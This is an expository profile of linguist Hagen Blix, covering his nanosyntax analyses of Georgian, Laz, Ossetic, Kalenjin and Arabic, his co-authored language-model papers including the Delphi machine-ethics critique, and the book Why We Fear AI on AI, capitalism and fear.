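# Hagen Blix: from linguistics to political writing on artificial intelligence

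## Training in linguistics and research on grammar, 2013 to 2023

Hagen Blix is a cognitive scientist and linguist in New York who writes about artificial intelligence for academic and general readers. Blix is best known for *Why We Fear AI* (2025), a book on AI, class and capitalism written with Ingeborg Glimmer. Blix spent most of the decade before it on a much narrower subject, the inner structure of words.

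Blix (2023), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists a bachelor's degree in linguistics from the University of Leipzig (2013), a master's degree in general linguistics from the University of Vienna (2016), and graduate study at New York University from 2016 to 2023. The Leipzig thesis was about the grammatical third person. The Vienna thesis, "Agreement in South Caucasian: A Spanning Account", already contained the topic and central idea of Blix's longest journal article. Blix's adviser in New York was Alec Marantz, one of the two founders of the theory that Blix tries to revise. Blix also taught introductory courses on language, gave a guest lecture series in Brno, and reviewed for journals including *Linguistic Inquiry* and *Glossa*.

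### What the research asks

Linguists who regard their field as a cognitive science study language as something that speakers know. An English speaker says "she sleeps" but "they sleep", usually without being able to state the rule. These linguists try to work out what mental system produces such forms, and how much of it children must already have when they start learning. For example, Bešlin (2025), in *Lexical Categories, (Re)categorization, and Locality in Morphosyntax*, asks whether each of several proposed parts of grammar has to belong to the learner's initial state.

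Syntax is the study of how sentences are built from words, and morphology is the study of how words are built from smaller meaningful parts. The "-s" in "sleeps" is an example of agreement, the marking on a verb that shows the person or number of its subject or, in some languages, its object. Most work before the 1990s kept the two fields apart, according to Kalin and Weisser (2023). It treated words as the smallest units of syntax and assumed that one part of the mind made them and another arranged them.

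Blix starts by rejecting that picture. If a single system builds both words and sentences, its raw material must be something smaller than words. Blix takes this material to be individual grammatical features, such as "plural" or "first person". This is the position of nanosyntax, a theory in which each feature has its own place in the sentence structure and a word part expresses a chunk of that structure. The theory must still explain how a speaker gets from a structure made of features to a string of pronounceable pieces, because the two often don't match.

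### One marker where two should be

Georgian shows the mismatch well. It belongs to the South Caucasian family, which Foley (2020) sets apart from the other languages of the Caucasus for the complex way in which features, and the nouns that control agreement, interact. A Georgian verb agrees with its object as well as its subject. Blix (2023), in *Interpreting Syntactic Structures (at PF)*, the New York dissertation, opens with two forms of the verb "see":

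- *gv-xedav-da*, "he saw us"
- *g-xedav-da-t*, "he saw you (plural)"

In both, *xedav* is the stem and *-da* marks a past tense with a third-person subject. In *g-xedav-da-t*, "he saw you", *g-* marks the object as second person and *-t* marks it as plural. In *gv-xedav-da*, "he saw us", the prefix *gv-* marks both person and number. A learner might well guess *m-xedav-da-t* instead, because Georgian also has a prefix *m-* for a first-person object, as in *m-xedav-da*, "he saw me".

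This is awkward for any theory that assigns each position on the verb to a fixed bundle of features. The object's person and number seem to share one position in "he saw us" but to have separate positions in "he saw you".

Blix's solution in *Spans in South Caucasian agreement* (2021, listed under 2020 in the CV) is spanning, the hypothesis that one piece of a word can express several neighbouring positions in the sentence structure at once. On this account, speakers memorise pieces, each paired with a stretch of features, and the number of markers on a verb depends on which pieces the language has rather than on fixed slots.

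Blix introduces the mechanism with a toy example using English "was" and "were". Suppose that the third person consists of one feature, the first person adds another on top, and the second person adds one more. "Was" is stored with the first-person features. A stored form can also express a smaller stretch of features, provided that the stretch starts from the same bottom feature and skips none, so "was" serves for the third person too ("I was", "she was"). "Were" is stored with the larger set of second-person features and could in principle express all three persons. But when two forms fit, the one with fewer unused features is preferred, so in the singular "were" expresses only the second person.

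For Georgian, Blix arranges everything the verb expresses in one column. The order from top to bottom is tense, subject number, subject person, object number and object person. Pronunciation is worked out from the bottom up, and each step is a search for a piece that covers more than the last one did.

In the Georgian for "he saw us", the bottom of the column holds the two features of a first-person object, and *m-* covers both. The next feature up is the object's plural. Georgian has a piece stored with exactly these three features, *gv-*, so *gv-* replaces *m-*. No piece extends from there into the subject's features, so the first round ends. Because *gv-* already expresses the object's plural, no suffix is needed for it.

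In "he saw you (plural)", the bottom holds the three features of a second-person object, which *g-* covers. The plural comes next, but Georgian has no piece that covers a second person together with its plural, so the round ends one step earlier. A new round begins there, and the suffix *-t* expresses the plural. On this account, the difference between "us" and "you" comes from which pieces Georgian has, and the underlying structure is the same.

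This may only restate the facts, since *gv-* is in the list because Georgian has it. Better evidence comes from Laz, a related language of Turkey's Black Sea region, which Blix studied with a speaker of the Pazar dialect. Laz has no counterpart to *gv-* and uses *m-* for both "me" and "us". If spanning is right, the plural of "us" should be left over in Laz, as the plural of "you" is in Georgian, and appear in the suffix. It does appear there in the Laz form *ce-m-ç-i-t*, which can mean "you (singular) beat us", "you (plural) beat me" or "you (plural) beat us", because one suffix marks a plural subject, a plural object or both. Georgian uses different forms for these three meanings. The present-tense agreement tables of the two languages differ in five of 22 cells, four of them because Laz lacks the prefix.

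### The rival account

Halle and Marantz had explained the same Georgian facts differently in *Distributed Morphology and the Pieces of Inflection* (1993). Blix keeps their view that syntax comes before pronunciation. But their building blocks are bundles of features, each of which provides one position for a marker. If this gives the wrong number of markers, rules adjust the structure before any sound is inserted.

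Georgian needs several such rules. The first- and second-person participants merge into a single unit in front of the verb. A rule called "fission" then splits off the plural as a separate unit, which appears as *-t*. Fission does not apply when the plural belongs to a first-person object, so that plural stays in place and is expressed by *gv-*. Another rule deletes the ending *-s* before *-t*, so "he draws you" is *g-xatav-s* when "you" is one person but normally *g-xatav-t* when "you" is several people. A further rule removes the plural unit after a third-person plural ending.

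Blix accepts that these rules produce the right forms but objects that they explain little. The exception in the fission rule and the entry for *gv-* both state the same fact, and rules this powerful could just as easily describe the reverse of the Georgian pattern. Spanning removes the need to delete *-s*. In "he draws you (plural)", the suffix *-t* expresses both the object's stranded plural and the feature directly above it, the subject's third person. *-s* would otherwise have expressed that third-person feature, so it is not needed.

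This is elegant, but it requires extra assumptions. The analysis has to select *-t* over another suffix, *-en*, and on a plain count the two tie, with three unused features each. Blix breaks the tie in a footnote by assuming that the present tense has more internal structure than the analysis shows. In another footnote, Blix acknowledges an "ad-hoc stipulation" for sentences in which a third-person object exceptionally triggers the plural. The analysis also relies on several silent affixes, and it needs a separate theory to explain why third-person objects usually don't trigger plural marking. It therefore uses fewer special assumptions than Halle and Marantz's, but the difference is smaller than the main text suggests.

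Linguists have not settled on Blix's answer. Socolof lists the paper among half a dozen recent analyses of Georgian agreement and then offers another. Bondarenko and Zompì, in *Leftover Agreement*, extend the comparison to all four South Caucasian languages and again find that a plural suffix for the object appears only where the prefix has not already expressed the plural. Svan behaves like Georgian, and Megrelian like Laz. This supports the central observation of Blix's paper, but not necessarily its mechanism. Bondarenko and Zompì keep the feature bundles and propose that whatever a prefix leaves unexpressed stays visible to syntax, where a higher position in the sentence can still agree with it. They cite effects in Svan and Georgian that look syntactic. If these effects are syntactic, they are a problem for Halle and Marantz's rules, and probably also for Blix's account, which treats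 the pattern as a product of pronunciation.

### Ossetic pronouns and Kalenjin nouns

Two later articles in *Glossa* apply the same approach to nouns and pronouns. *Phrasal Spellout and Partial Overwrite* (Blix 2021) is about the procedure for matching grammatical structure to pronunciation. In the version of nanosyntax then current, a speaker's grammar adds one feature at a time and must find a pronunciation after each step. It first tries to express the whole structure with one piece, then tries two ways of rearranging it. If all three fail, it backtracks, undoing what it built and trying the next option at an earlier stage.

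Backtracking raises the maximum number of stages for a structure of *n* features from about 3*n* to 3ⁿ. For ten features, the maximum rises from 30 to 59,049, although Blix notes that this worst case is unlikely because dead ends are not explored further.

The main argument for backtracking came from Iron Ossetic, where the pronoun *max*, "we", has the same form in the nominative, accusative and genitive. It must therefore be stored with the features of all three cases. The instrumental is *max-æj*, and there is reason to think that the ending *-æj* contains those same case features. Both pieces would then express the same part of the structure, and backtracking solves this by dismantling that part and starting again. Blix instead stores *max* with two branches, one for the pronoun and one for case. When *-æj* is added, it takes over the case branch, *max* keeps the other, and nothing has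 to be undone. This makes the stored entries more complex, but nanosyntacticians already used such entries for other purposes.

The second article, Blix (2022), in *Interface Legibility and Nominal Classification*, concerns Kipsigis, a language of Kenya in the Kalenjin group. English nouns add an ending for the plural. Kalenjin nouns fall into three classes, which Blix illustrates from the related variety Endo-Marakwet:

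| Meaning | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| rhino | *kipaw* | *kipaw-tiin* |
| elephant | *peel-yaan* | *peel* |
| duck | *pata-yaan* | *pat-een* |

The linguist Maria Kouneli, whose fieldwork supplied all the Kipsigis data, had proposed that each noun carries a hidden feature with three possible settings, and that an ending appears only when the noun's actual number differs from its setting. Blix objects that such a feature has no visible effect on the syntax of countable nouns and seems to exist only to sort them into classes.

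The alternative is that the nouns are stored with different amounts of structure. *Kipaw* includes the singular, so only the plural needs an ending. *Pata* includes no number at all and needs an ending for both. *Peel* is stored with singular and plural features together, in an arrangement that arises only once the plural has been added. The plural matches that arrangement exactly and takes no ending, but a bare singular does not match it and has to take *-yaan*. The two linguists agree about the facts, but Blix's account has a simpler syntax. *Singulatives in Hasawi Arabic and Welsh*, a handout from July 2026, takes up the idea and applies it to Arabic pairs such as *keek*, "cake", and *keek-ah*, "one cake".

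### The dissertation

The dissertation collects these three articles and adds a chapter on Arabic, which Blix had circulated as a manuscript since 2018. The "PF" in the dissertation's title stands for "phonetic form", linguists' term for the point at which a structure receives its pronunciation. In the introduction, Blix spells out the articles' shared claim that the smallest units of syntax are single features and that sound attaches only to larger structures built from them.

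In the Arabic chapter, Blix tests this on a hard case, the marker *t*. In the singular of one verb form, *t-aktub-a* and *y-aktub-a* distinguish "she" from "he", so *t* seems to mean feminine. In the plural, *t-aktub-na* and *y-aktub-na* distinguish "you" from "they" when both are feminine, so *t* seems to mean second person. In the past tense, *t* comes after the stem, directly in *katab-t-a* ("you wrote") but after a vowel in *katab-a-t* ("she wrote"). Blix posits a single marker, where many linguists would posit two that happen to sound alike. It is stored with a gender-and-number part and a person part, which can work together or separately. They work together in "she", but in the feminine "they" the plural feature comes between them, so they can't work together and *y* is used instead.

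This analysis produces a pattern that nanosyntax normally rules out, in which second and third person share the prefix *t* while the first person, which lies between them in size, has a different one. Blix acknowledges this and notes that another linguist rejects this kind of entry for that reason. He also treats sound differently across the chapters, attaching it to spans in the Georgian and Arabic ones and to whole phrases in the other two. He regards the two views as compatible but does not merge them into one system.

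In the acknowledgments, Blix writes that it took "a surprisingly long time" to work out with Marantz where the two agreed and disagreed. In the text, Blix presents the break as faithful to Distributed Morphology's principle that syntactic structure extends all the way down into the word, and wants to take that principle more literally than the theory's founders did.

The CV ends in July 2023 and lists no post after the doctorate. *Domain Regeneration* (Ju, Blix and Williams, 2025), a paper on language models, still gives New York University as Blix's affiliation, without a title or position. Blix's own publication list, *Academic Writing*, has no new work on the grammar of particular languages after the dissertation.

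## Research on language models and machine ethics, 2019 to 2025

Alongside the grammar research, Blix co-wrote four papers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The first has 16 authors. Adina Williams, a researcher at Facebook (later Meta), worked on the other three.

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce plausible text. In training, it receives a passage with a word missing and assigns a probability to every word that might fill the gap. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the original word and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to make that word more likely next time. After many such steps, the model's probabilities approximate the patterns in the training text. Some models fill gaps in the middle of a sentence, while chatbots predict the next word.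 Developers usually add a shorter stage called fine-tuning, in which the model learns a particular task from examples.

Nobody gives a language model rules of grammar, yet it can produce grammatical sentences. Linguists wanted to know which rules models had learned from examples alone. They already studied speakers by asking which of two almost identical sentences is acceptable, and they could test models on the same pairs.

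### Five tests of one grammatical rule

*Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language* (Warstadt, Cao and colleagues, 2019) tested the linguistic knowledge of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, which Google had released the year before. The paper grew out of a linguistics seminar at New York University. Blix was one of six authors who framed and organised it, while others built the test sentences or ran the experiments.

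The rule they chose concerns negative polarity items, words such as "ever" or "any" that are acceptable only in certain settings, for example under negation. "Mary hasn't eaten any cookies" is fine, but "Mary has eaten any cookies" is not. "Any cookies haven't been eaten" is also unacceptable, despite its negation, because "any" lies outside the negation's scope, the part of the sentence that the negation affects.

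Questions, conditionals, superlatives and words like "only" and "rarely" also permit "any", and linguists don't agree on what these settings have in common. According to a popular theory, they all allow inferences from a larger set to a smaller one. For example, "I haven't been to France" implies "I haven't been to Paris", whereas "I have been to France" doesn't imply "I have been to Paris". But the theory does not cover questions or "only".

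The group generated 136,000 sentences covering nine such settings. In one pair, "Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery" is acceptable, and the version with "say that" in place of "wonder whether" is not. They then tested BERT in five ways:

| Method | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability judgment | After fine-tuning, BERT labels a single sentence correctly | Perfect on a setting included in the fine-tuning. On a new setting, above 0.9 for conditionals and negation but 0.58 for simple questions (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
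| Absolute pairs | The fine-tuned model labels both sentences of a pair correctly | Nearly perfect if the pair differs in the polarity item, worse if it differs in the permitting word or in scope |
| Gradient pairs | The fine-tuned model scores the acceptable sentence higher | Nearly perfect throughout |
| Gap filling | Without fine-tuning, BERT gives the acceptable word a higher probability | 76 to 93% if the polarity item differs, much more variable if the permitting word differs |
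| Probing | A small added classifier detects a grammatical feature in BERT's internal numbers | Near ceiling for the presence of a permitting word, inconsistent for scope |

The results differ mainly because some tests are harder than others. If the model gives a good sentence a 90% chance of being acceptable and its bad counterpart 80%, it passes the gradient test but fails the absolute one. A researcher who had run only the gradient test would have concluded that BERT had mastered the rule. In the probing test, a simple baseline that ignores word order also detected the permitting words almost perfectly, so BERT's success there may reflect only which words tend to occur together, which is not enough to work out scope.

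Human raters were not perfect either. On a sample of 500 sentences, their judgments matched the intended labels 82.8% of the time.

BERT is now an old model, and its scores are weak evidence about the models of 2026. The advice to use several tests still applies, because any model can score well on an easy test despite a weakness.

### How predictable are noun classes?

*Predicting Declension Class from Form and Meaning* (Williams, Pimentel and colleagues, 2020) measures how much a noun's sound and meaning help to predict its declension class, a question close to Blix's work on Kalenjin nouns. Blix was the fourth of six authors. Nouns in the same declension class follow the same pattern across all their forms. German nouns, for example, form their plurals in many ways: *Hund*, "dog", becomes *Hunde*, but *Insekt* becomes *Insekten*, *Radio* becomes *Radios* and *Mutter*, "mother", becomes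 *Mütter*. Linguists had long thought that sound and meaning give imperfect clues to a noun's class.

Their measure was mutual information, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If H(C) is the average uncertainty about a noun's class, and H(C | W) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows its written form, then the form is worth the difference:

MI(C; W) = H(C) − H(C | W)

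To estimate the remaining uncertainty, the group trained small neural networks to predict a noun's class. One network used the noun's spelling, which tracks pronunciation fairly closely in Czech and German. Another used a numerical summary of the contexts in which the noun occurs on Wikipedia, as a stand-in for its meaning. All the estimates assume that the noun's gender is known, because gender alone provides a good deal of information about class.

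| | Czech | German |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,672 nouns in 13 classes | 3,684 nouns in 16 classes |
| Uncertainty about class, given gender | 1.35 bits | 2.17 bits |
| Removed by form | 0.79 bits (59%) | 0.57 bits (26%) |
| Removed by meaning | 0.53 bits (39%) | 0.29 bits (14%) |
| Removed by both together | 0.98 bits (73%) | 0.67 bits (31%) |

In both languages, a word's form is a better clue to its class than its meaning, though the two clues partly overlap. In German, 1.5 bits of uncertainty remain even with both clues, which is roughly equivalent to choosing among three equally likely classes. Some classes are especially odd, such as one that includes the words for parrots, peacocks, tractors and pastors.

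These findings are about Czech and German, and the networks were used only as measuring instruments, so later progress in AI does not make the findings obsolete. A better network might detect clues that these ones missed, which would raise the estimates.

### Delphi and the ethics of the crowd

Blix's largest role was in the third paper, a critique of a system that gave moral verdicts. Blix and Zeerak Talat, then at Simon Fraser University in Canada, are its joint first authors.

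In October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a system that gave moral judgments on situations users typed in. In examples from *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), Delphi judged that "killing a bear" is wrong, that doing so "to save a child" is okay, and that doing so "to please a child" is wrong. The team took a model that already answered common-sense questions and fine-tuned it on 1.7 million moral judgments from crowdworkers. Many of the situations came from Reddit, particularly a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

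On unseen examples from the same collection, Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-3 was 60.2%, rising to 82.8% when the prompt included worked examples.

Delphi's public demo received more than four million queries. One answer approved of genocide "if it creates jobs". According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, another approved of spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days.

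Most critics concentrated on such answers. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) instead examined how the project worked, including whether its annotators were as diverse as the Delphi team suggested. The conference version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), appeared the following summer. It omits the passage on diversity and criticizes the task itself, with an argument that would apply even if the annotators had been perfectly representative.

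Some objections concern the data. Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise rather than immoral. It also treated a religious rule about coffee and a political question about the flag as moral matters. The word "should" creates a similar problem, because "should I do my homework?" can be a question about wishes, goals or rules, and only a question about rules could be ethical. Short descriptions also leave out context that people rely on. In an experiment the paper cites, participants resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

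Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it records what people believe. Talat and colleagues' central objection is that its verdicts are normative, because a verdict such as "it's wrong" is a claim about how things ought to be. This distinction affects how to interpret disagreement among the annotators, which belongs in a description of public opinion but makes a guide to conduct contradict itself.

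Delphi settles such conflicts by going with the prevailing view. The critics compare this to a well-known contest in which the average of a crowd's guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that could be measured independently, but moral questions have no such measurement. Majorities have supported slavery and still support discrimination against Roma in parts of Europe. Views on slavery and homosexuality changed because people argued with the majority. With a model there is nobody to argue with, and the critics call the result "populism without democracy".

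The same problem affects responsibility, since crowdworkers can answer for their own judgments but don't control how a model uses them, and the model can't answer for anything. The paper therefore concludes that such a system would be "unsafe at any accuracy". It recommends building in safeguards directly, as carmakers do with seat belts, which protect people without any understanding of ethics.

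Blix notes on a personal website that *The New York Times* and *Psychology Today* covered the paper. Jiang and colleagues, the Delphi team, responded to the paper's first version when they revised their own paper in 2022. They point out that surveys such as the World Values Survey have reported people's moral opinions for decades without endorsing them.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A survey reports that a certain share of respondents think something is wrong, whereas Delphi printed "it's wrong" without indicating whose opinion this was. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), an independent analysis, found that Delphi's answers tended to mirror the moral principles of the groups its annotators came from, as critics had predicted. The team's later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), is more careful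 about this. It describes a system that predicts the judgments of US participants and reports that most of the crowdworkers were educated and white.

The team also accepts that the crowd can be wrong. It tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements assigning human rights to different groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often for poor or homeless people and people from countries in conflict. Extra training on questions about identity roughly halved the rate. Jiang and colleagues present such corrections as a step towards the method of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that principles of justice and everyday judgments should be used to revise each other. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about majorities, but not to the one about debate, because somebody still has to choose the principles and users have no say in them.

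The critics' own position has weaknesses. They support their claim that language models lack the capacities needed for moral debate mainly by citing two papers from 2020 and 2021. Responsibility need not disappear, since the law can hold the company that deploys a system liable. The seat belt is also a poor model for a chatbot, because millions of people now use chatbots for help with decisions, and a chatbot that declines to give a moral opinion still influences what the user does next.

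Delphi's error rates and strange answers apply only to Delphi, and the paper's doubt that any neural network could handle ambiguous language is much less convincing now. The objections to averaging opinions and to the lack of debate do not depend on a model's accuracy, so they still hold in 2026 wherever developers treat pooled opinion as the correct answer. Researchers often do this when they test models. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on matching human judgments in curated scenarios.

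### Model text compared with human text

The most recent of the four papers returns to grammar. Ju and colleagues tested whether models can reproduce the style of a particular kind of text by comparing human writing with model-written versions of the same material. They gave each model the first 256 words of a Wikipedia article, or the first 180 words of a news story, and had it write the rest. For threads from "Explain Like I'm 5", an online forum where people answer questions in simple terms, the model received only the title. The collections held about 6.4 million Wikipedia articles, 600,000 news stories and 600,000 threads. Most experiments used Meta's Llama 2, with two later Llama models and two from the French company Mistral for comparison.

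A parser, a program that draws the structure of a sentence as a tree, then analysed every sentence. From these trees the authors took four measures:

- the depth of the tree
- the number of different grammatical relations in it
- the number of different phrase types
- the Yngve score, which is higher when more of the structure branches to the left

They added a standard readability score based on the length of words and sentences.

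Across five measures and three text sources, the main Llama models' text varied less than the human text in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was tree depth in the forum answers. The model text also had fewer extreme values on three measures. Unusually high Yngve scores, for example, come from rare sentences such as "That she left early surprised everyone", where a whole clause is the subject. Many linguists regard such structures as evidence that grammar can embed one structure inside another without limit, so the scarcity of these structures interests them more than a small shift in the average would.

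The averages also changed. The paper suggests that models exaggerate each style, making encyclopedic and news text more complex and simple explanations simpler. The evidence for this is mixed, because the forum explanations became simpler on only two of the five measures, readability and the Yngve score, and the Yngve score also fell slightly for news. The data do show that the models don't write everything in one neutral style.

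Reading the output revealed differences that the measures did not capture. Llama 2 changed British spellings to American ones and ended encyclopedia articles with essay-like conclusions. Its article on the letter A, for example, ended by praising the letter as "important and versatile". In news stories, it added quotations attributed to famous people, including Warren Buffett, and it ended some stories like advertisements.

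Some of the narrowing is unsurprising, since the study compares a single model with many thousands of human writers. The study also used only one setting for the randomness of the output, and a higher one might have produced more variety. The exact figures apply to the five models tested, all of them older than the leading systems of 2026, and new measurements are needed to show whether newer models follow the same pattern. The cause of the uniformity is also unclear. The paper mentions fine-tuning as a possible influence, but the study used models already fine-tuned to follow instructions and did not compare them with versions that had only learned to predict text.

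## Writing Why We Fear AI with Ingeborg Glimmer

By Blix's own account, the interest in politics came before the interest in AI. Blix had long cared about political organising but kept it separate from science, and chose linguistics partly because the field seemed to have no practical application. After engineers built programs that produce language, Blix began to study them. In *Why We Fear AI w/ Hagen Blix*, a Convergence Magazine podcast interview, Blix recalls starting out of "relatively apolitical" curiosity and soon wondering what the models meant politically.

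Little about Ingeborg Glimmer is public. Blix calls her a friend on a personal web page about *Why We Fear AI* and, in the interview, describes her as a computer scientist and industry researcher. The publisher adds that she lives in Germany and works on machine learning, the statistical methods behind language models. The two had been talking about AI for some time before they wrote about it. They started with the text that companies use to train models, and asked what it means for a company to absorb so much public writing into a private product. They then asked how engineers could build a tool without knowing why it works. Both questions led them to the history of computing and economic policy.

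Common Notions, a press in Brooklyn and Philadelphia, published *Why We Fear AI* (Blix and Glimmer, 2025) as a 208-page paperback. The press's page for the book gives 11 March 2025 as the publication date. An Australian bookseller lists it under 24 April, probably the date it went on sale there, so the March date is the better one for first publication.

### A will with nobody behind it

Blix and Glimmer begin their argument with oil. People built the wells and operate them, and hardly anyone wants a ruined climate, yet nobody seems able to stop extracting oil. Blix and Glimmer explain this through capital, meaning assets such as money, machines or patents that their owners use to gain more assets. An oil well is a piece of technology that can extract oil, but as capital it has to, because an asset that no longer brings in a profit is no longer capital.

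Blix and Glimmer write about the "will" of capital. Blix explained the idea to Convergence Magazine with the example of an ExxonMobil chief executive who reads about climate change and decides to drill less. Expected profits fall, the share price drops, and the shareholders vote in someone willing to drill. Even if every executive and shareholder were replaced, the company would still behave as if it wanted the oil.

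In *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, a review for the left-wing magazine *Cosmonaut*, Villarreal (2025) objects that capitalists are freer than this idea implies. When they face little competition, they can decide together not to invest, and Villarreal thinks the decay of industry in recent decades shows that they have done so. Villarreal adds that Blix and Glimmer mostly apply the idea to the pressure to automate, where it works better.

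The objection is fair. The ExxonMobil example assumes that rivals would take the company's place and that shareholders can dismiss the executive. But some founders hold so many votes that nobody can dismiss them, and a company with few competitors can give up some profit and survive. Blix and Glimmer's claim that no chief executive is "properly free to will otherwise" is therefore too strong, although the pressure they describe is real and many companies cannot resist it for long.

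People find it hard to imagine such a pressure without a person exerting it. Blix and Glimmer draw here on the cultural critic Mark Fisher, who called the absence of anyone at the centre of capitalism "radically unthinkable". Blix gives the example of a government that sells off its railway. Passengers disappointed by the service blame the government, even though it no longer runs the trains.

The next step comes from linguistics, Blix's own field. Listeners constantly guess what a speaker has in mind. If someone at dinner asks whether you can pass the salt, you pass it, because you have worked out why they asked. If a friend tells you "I ate some of the cake", you conclude that there is some left. Emily Bender and three co-authors argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that readers do the same with text from a language model, although nobody meant anything by it. Blix adds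 that readers cannot stop doing this, even when they know that a machine produced the text.

People already live with capital's constant drive for more, a will that belongs to nobody, and now they also read text that nobody wrote. Blix and Glimmer suspect that people merge the two experiences and imagine one being behind both, a machine that speaks and always wants more.

Blix and Glimmer find this machine in a well-known thought experiment. Engineers build a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paper clips, and it turns practically the whole Earth into paper clips, with fatal results for humanity. Blix and Glimmer see the story as a factory version of Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, later filmed by Disney, in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. They think that people who tell the paperclip story are describing a company without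 noticing, because a boardroom also works on the principle that more is always better, and the oil well is already doing to the planet what the paperclip machine does in the story. In their view, the story wrongly blames the intelligence of the tool instead of the purpose for which its owners use it.

Matthew Kirschenbaum, a professor of artificial intelligence and English at the University of Virginia, reviewed the book for Critical Inquiry and admired this part of it. In a passage that the publisher quotes, he writes that Blix and Glimmer may be the first to propose "a real structural homology" between AI and capitalism, meaning that the two share a structure and don't merely influence each other. He calls the book "original and important" and considers an AI future exactly as inevitable as capitalism.

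But a shared structure does not show that one thing causes people to fear the other. Blix and Glimmer accurately call their idea a suspicion. Psychologists have good evidence that listeners infer intentions, but Blix and Glimmer cite no experiment in which people confuse the author of a text with the pressures of a market. Goethe's poem also fits their idea poorly, because people could imagine a tool that won't stop long before there were oil companies. Goethe wrote the poem in 1797, and the Greek writer Lucian told a version of the story in the second century.

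The thought experiment also has a point that Blix and Glimmer's reading leaves out. Philosophers use it to argue that an AI could be extremely capable and still have a worthless goal, and that a capable machine pursuing almost any goal without limit would use up things people need. This would be true whether a charity or a company built the machine. Blix and Glimmer may well be right about why the story sounds familiar, but that wouldn't refute this argument.

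### Why "it's only marketing" is not enough

A simpler explanation for the nightmares is that AI companies spread them to sell their products. Ball makes this argument in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, 2026), calling the extinction story one that the industry itself has imposed.

Blix and Glimmer accept much of the argument that talk of extinction serves the AI industry. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told a venture capital conference in 2023 that the best case was almost too good to imagine and the worst was "lights out for all of us". Such warnings make AI seem powerful, which appeals to investors. They also note that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, calls AI an existential risk. Schmidt chaired a US government commission that recommended buying AI weapons and surveillance systems, and he has funded or helped to direct companies that sell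 them. Talk of extinction also helps the industry by making present harms such as discrimination and energy use look minor.

Marketing gives a company a reason to tell a frightening story about AI, but it doesn't explain why the story grips its audience, most of whom don't sell chatbots. Blix and Glimmer draw on the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who said that most fears about AI are "best understood as fears about capitalism". If Chiang is right, people in different economic positions should interpret the same story differently.

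Blix and Glimmer give the example of workers who shelve goods in an Amazon warehouse. Amazon uses video software to score the speed and quality of their work, which managers used to judge. Managers still receive the scores, and the company still decides what counts as good work. But the workers' jobs depend on a machine's score, so their ordinary shifts are not very different from a film about machines taking over.

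Professionals owe their income and standing to work that society regards as intelligent. Blix and Glimmer think these professionals fear being treated like the people below them. They point out that Amazon automated the supervision of shelving before the shelving itself because supervision, though it ranks higher, turned out to be easier to automate. In their view, it is the supervising software that reminds people of Skynet, the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, because this software holds power over people. AI researchers are in a particularly uncomfortable position because the companies that pay them may dismiss them for talking openly about risks. *Stochastic Parrots* had four authors, two of whom lost their jobs at Google soon after the paper became public.

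An executive can experience the drive for profit as personal ambition, and so has less reason to feel oppressed by it. An early description of Blix and Glimmer's book suggests that the fear of an AI uprising can also be a fear of revolution, which would make sense for people with something to lose. Blix gave Convergence Magazine a different explanation. Most rich people would prefer a habitable planet but can't imagine giving up their wealth, so climate catastrophe looks inevitable to them, and a story about an unstoppable machine fits that feeling.

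Villarreal finds all this "a bit too neat" and doubts that people fear surveillance software more than robots. Comments under Boston Dynamics' robot videos suggest to Villarreal that people fear general abilities, which anyone could use for anything. Villarreal also points out that the movement warning about runaway AI began almost twenty years ago among isolated teenagers on internet forums such as LessWrong, not among successful professionals defending their rank.

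Comments under videos are poor evidence, and a comparison between two Amazon systems is not much better. Surveying people in different jobs about what exactly they fear about AI would be a more direct test. The history of LessWrong is a more serious problem because it makes class an unlikely explanation of where stories of AI doom came from, though it does not refute the claim that those stories now appeal to professionals for reasons of class.

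### Enclosure and the sense that there is no alternative

These ideas about will and class take up the introduction and the short first chapter. The second chapter, the longest, is about neoliberalism, the doctrine that markets should organise as much of society as possible. Working Library's *Promises and perils*, a reader's note on the book, quotes the end of this chapter, where Blix and Glimmer list five developments that they think people recognise in stories about AI:

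- technology that its users cannot understand
- labour that disappears from view
- enclosure
- the spread of bureaucracy
- the sense that there is no alternative

Blix explains the first of these by comparing email with a hammer. Someone might well say "I know how to use email but not how an email server works", but nobody would say that about a hammer. People used to be able to open a transistor radio and look at the circuits, but manufacturers glue smartphones shut. A language model is even harder to understand, because its own engineers know how they trained it but not exactly what it has learned. It also hides labour, since its answers draw on the writing of a vast number of people without showing whose work they used.

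Villarreal agrees that manufacturers make many devices needlessly hard to understand, but does not think the complaint applies to AI. Researchers are finding ways to examine how these models work internally, and people can use the models to learn about other things. With a chatbot's help, Villarreal wrote a program for saving web pages as e-books in a few days, in a largely unfamiliar programming language. This is only one person's experience, but it shows that people can learn from using a tool whose inner workings are obscure.

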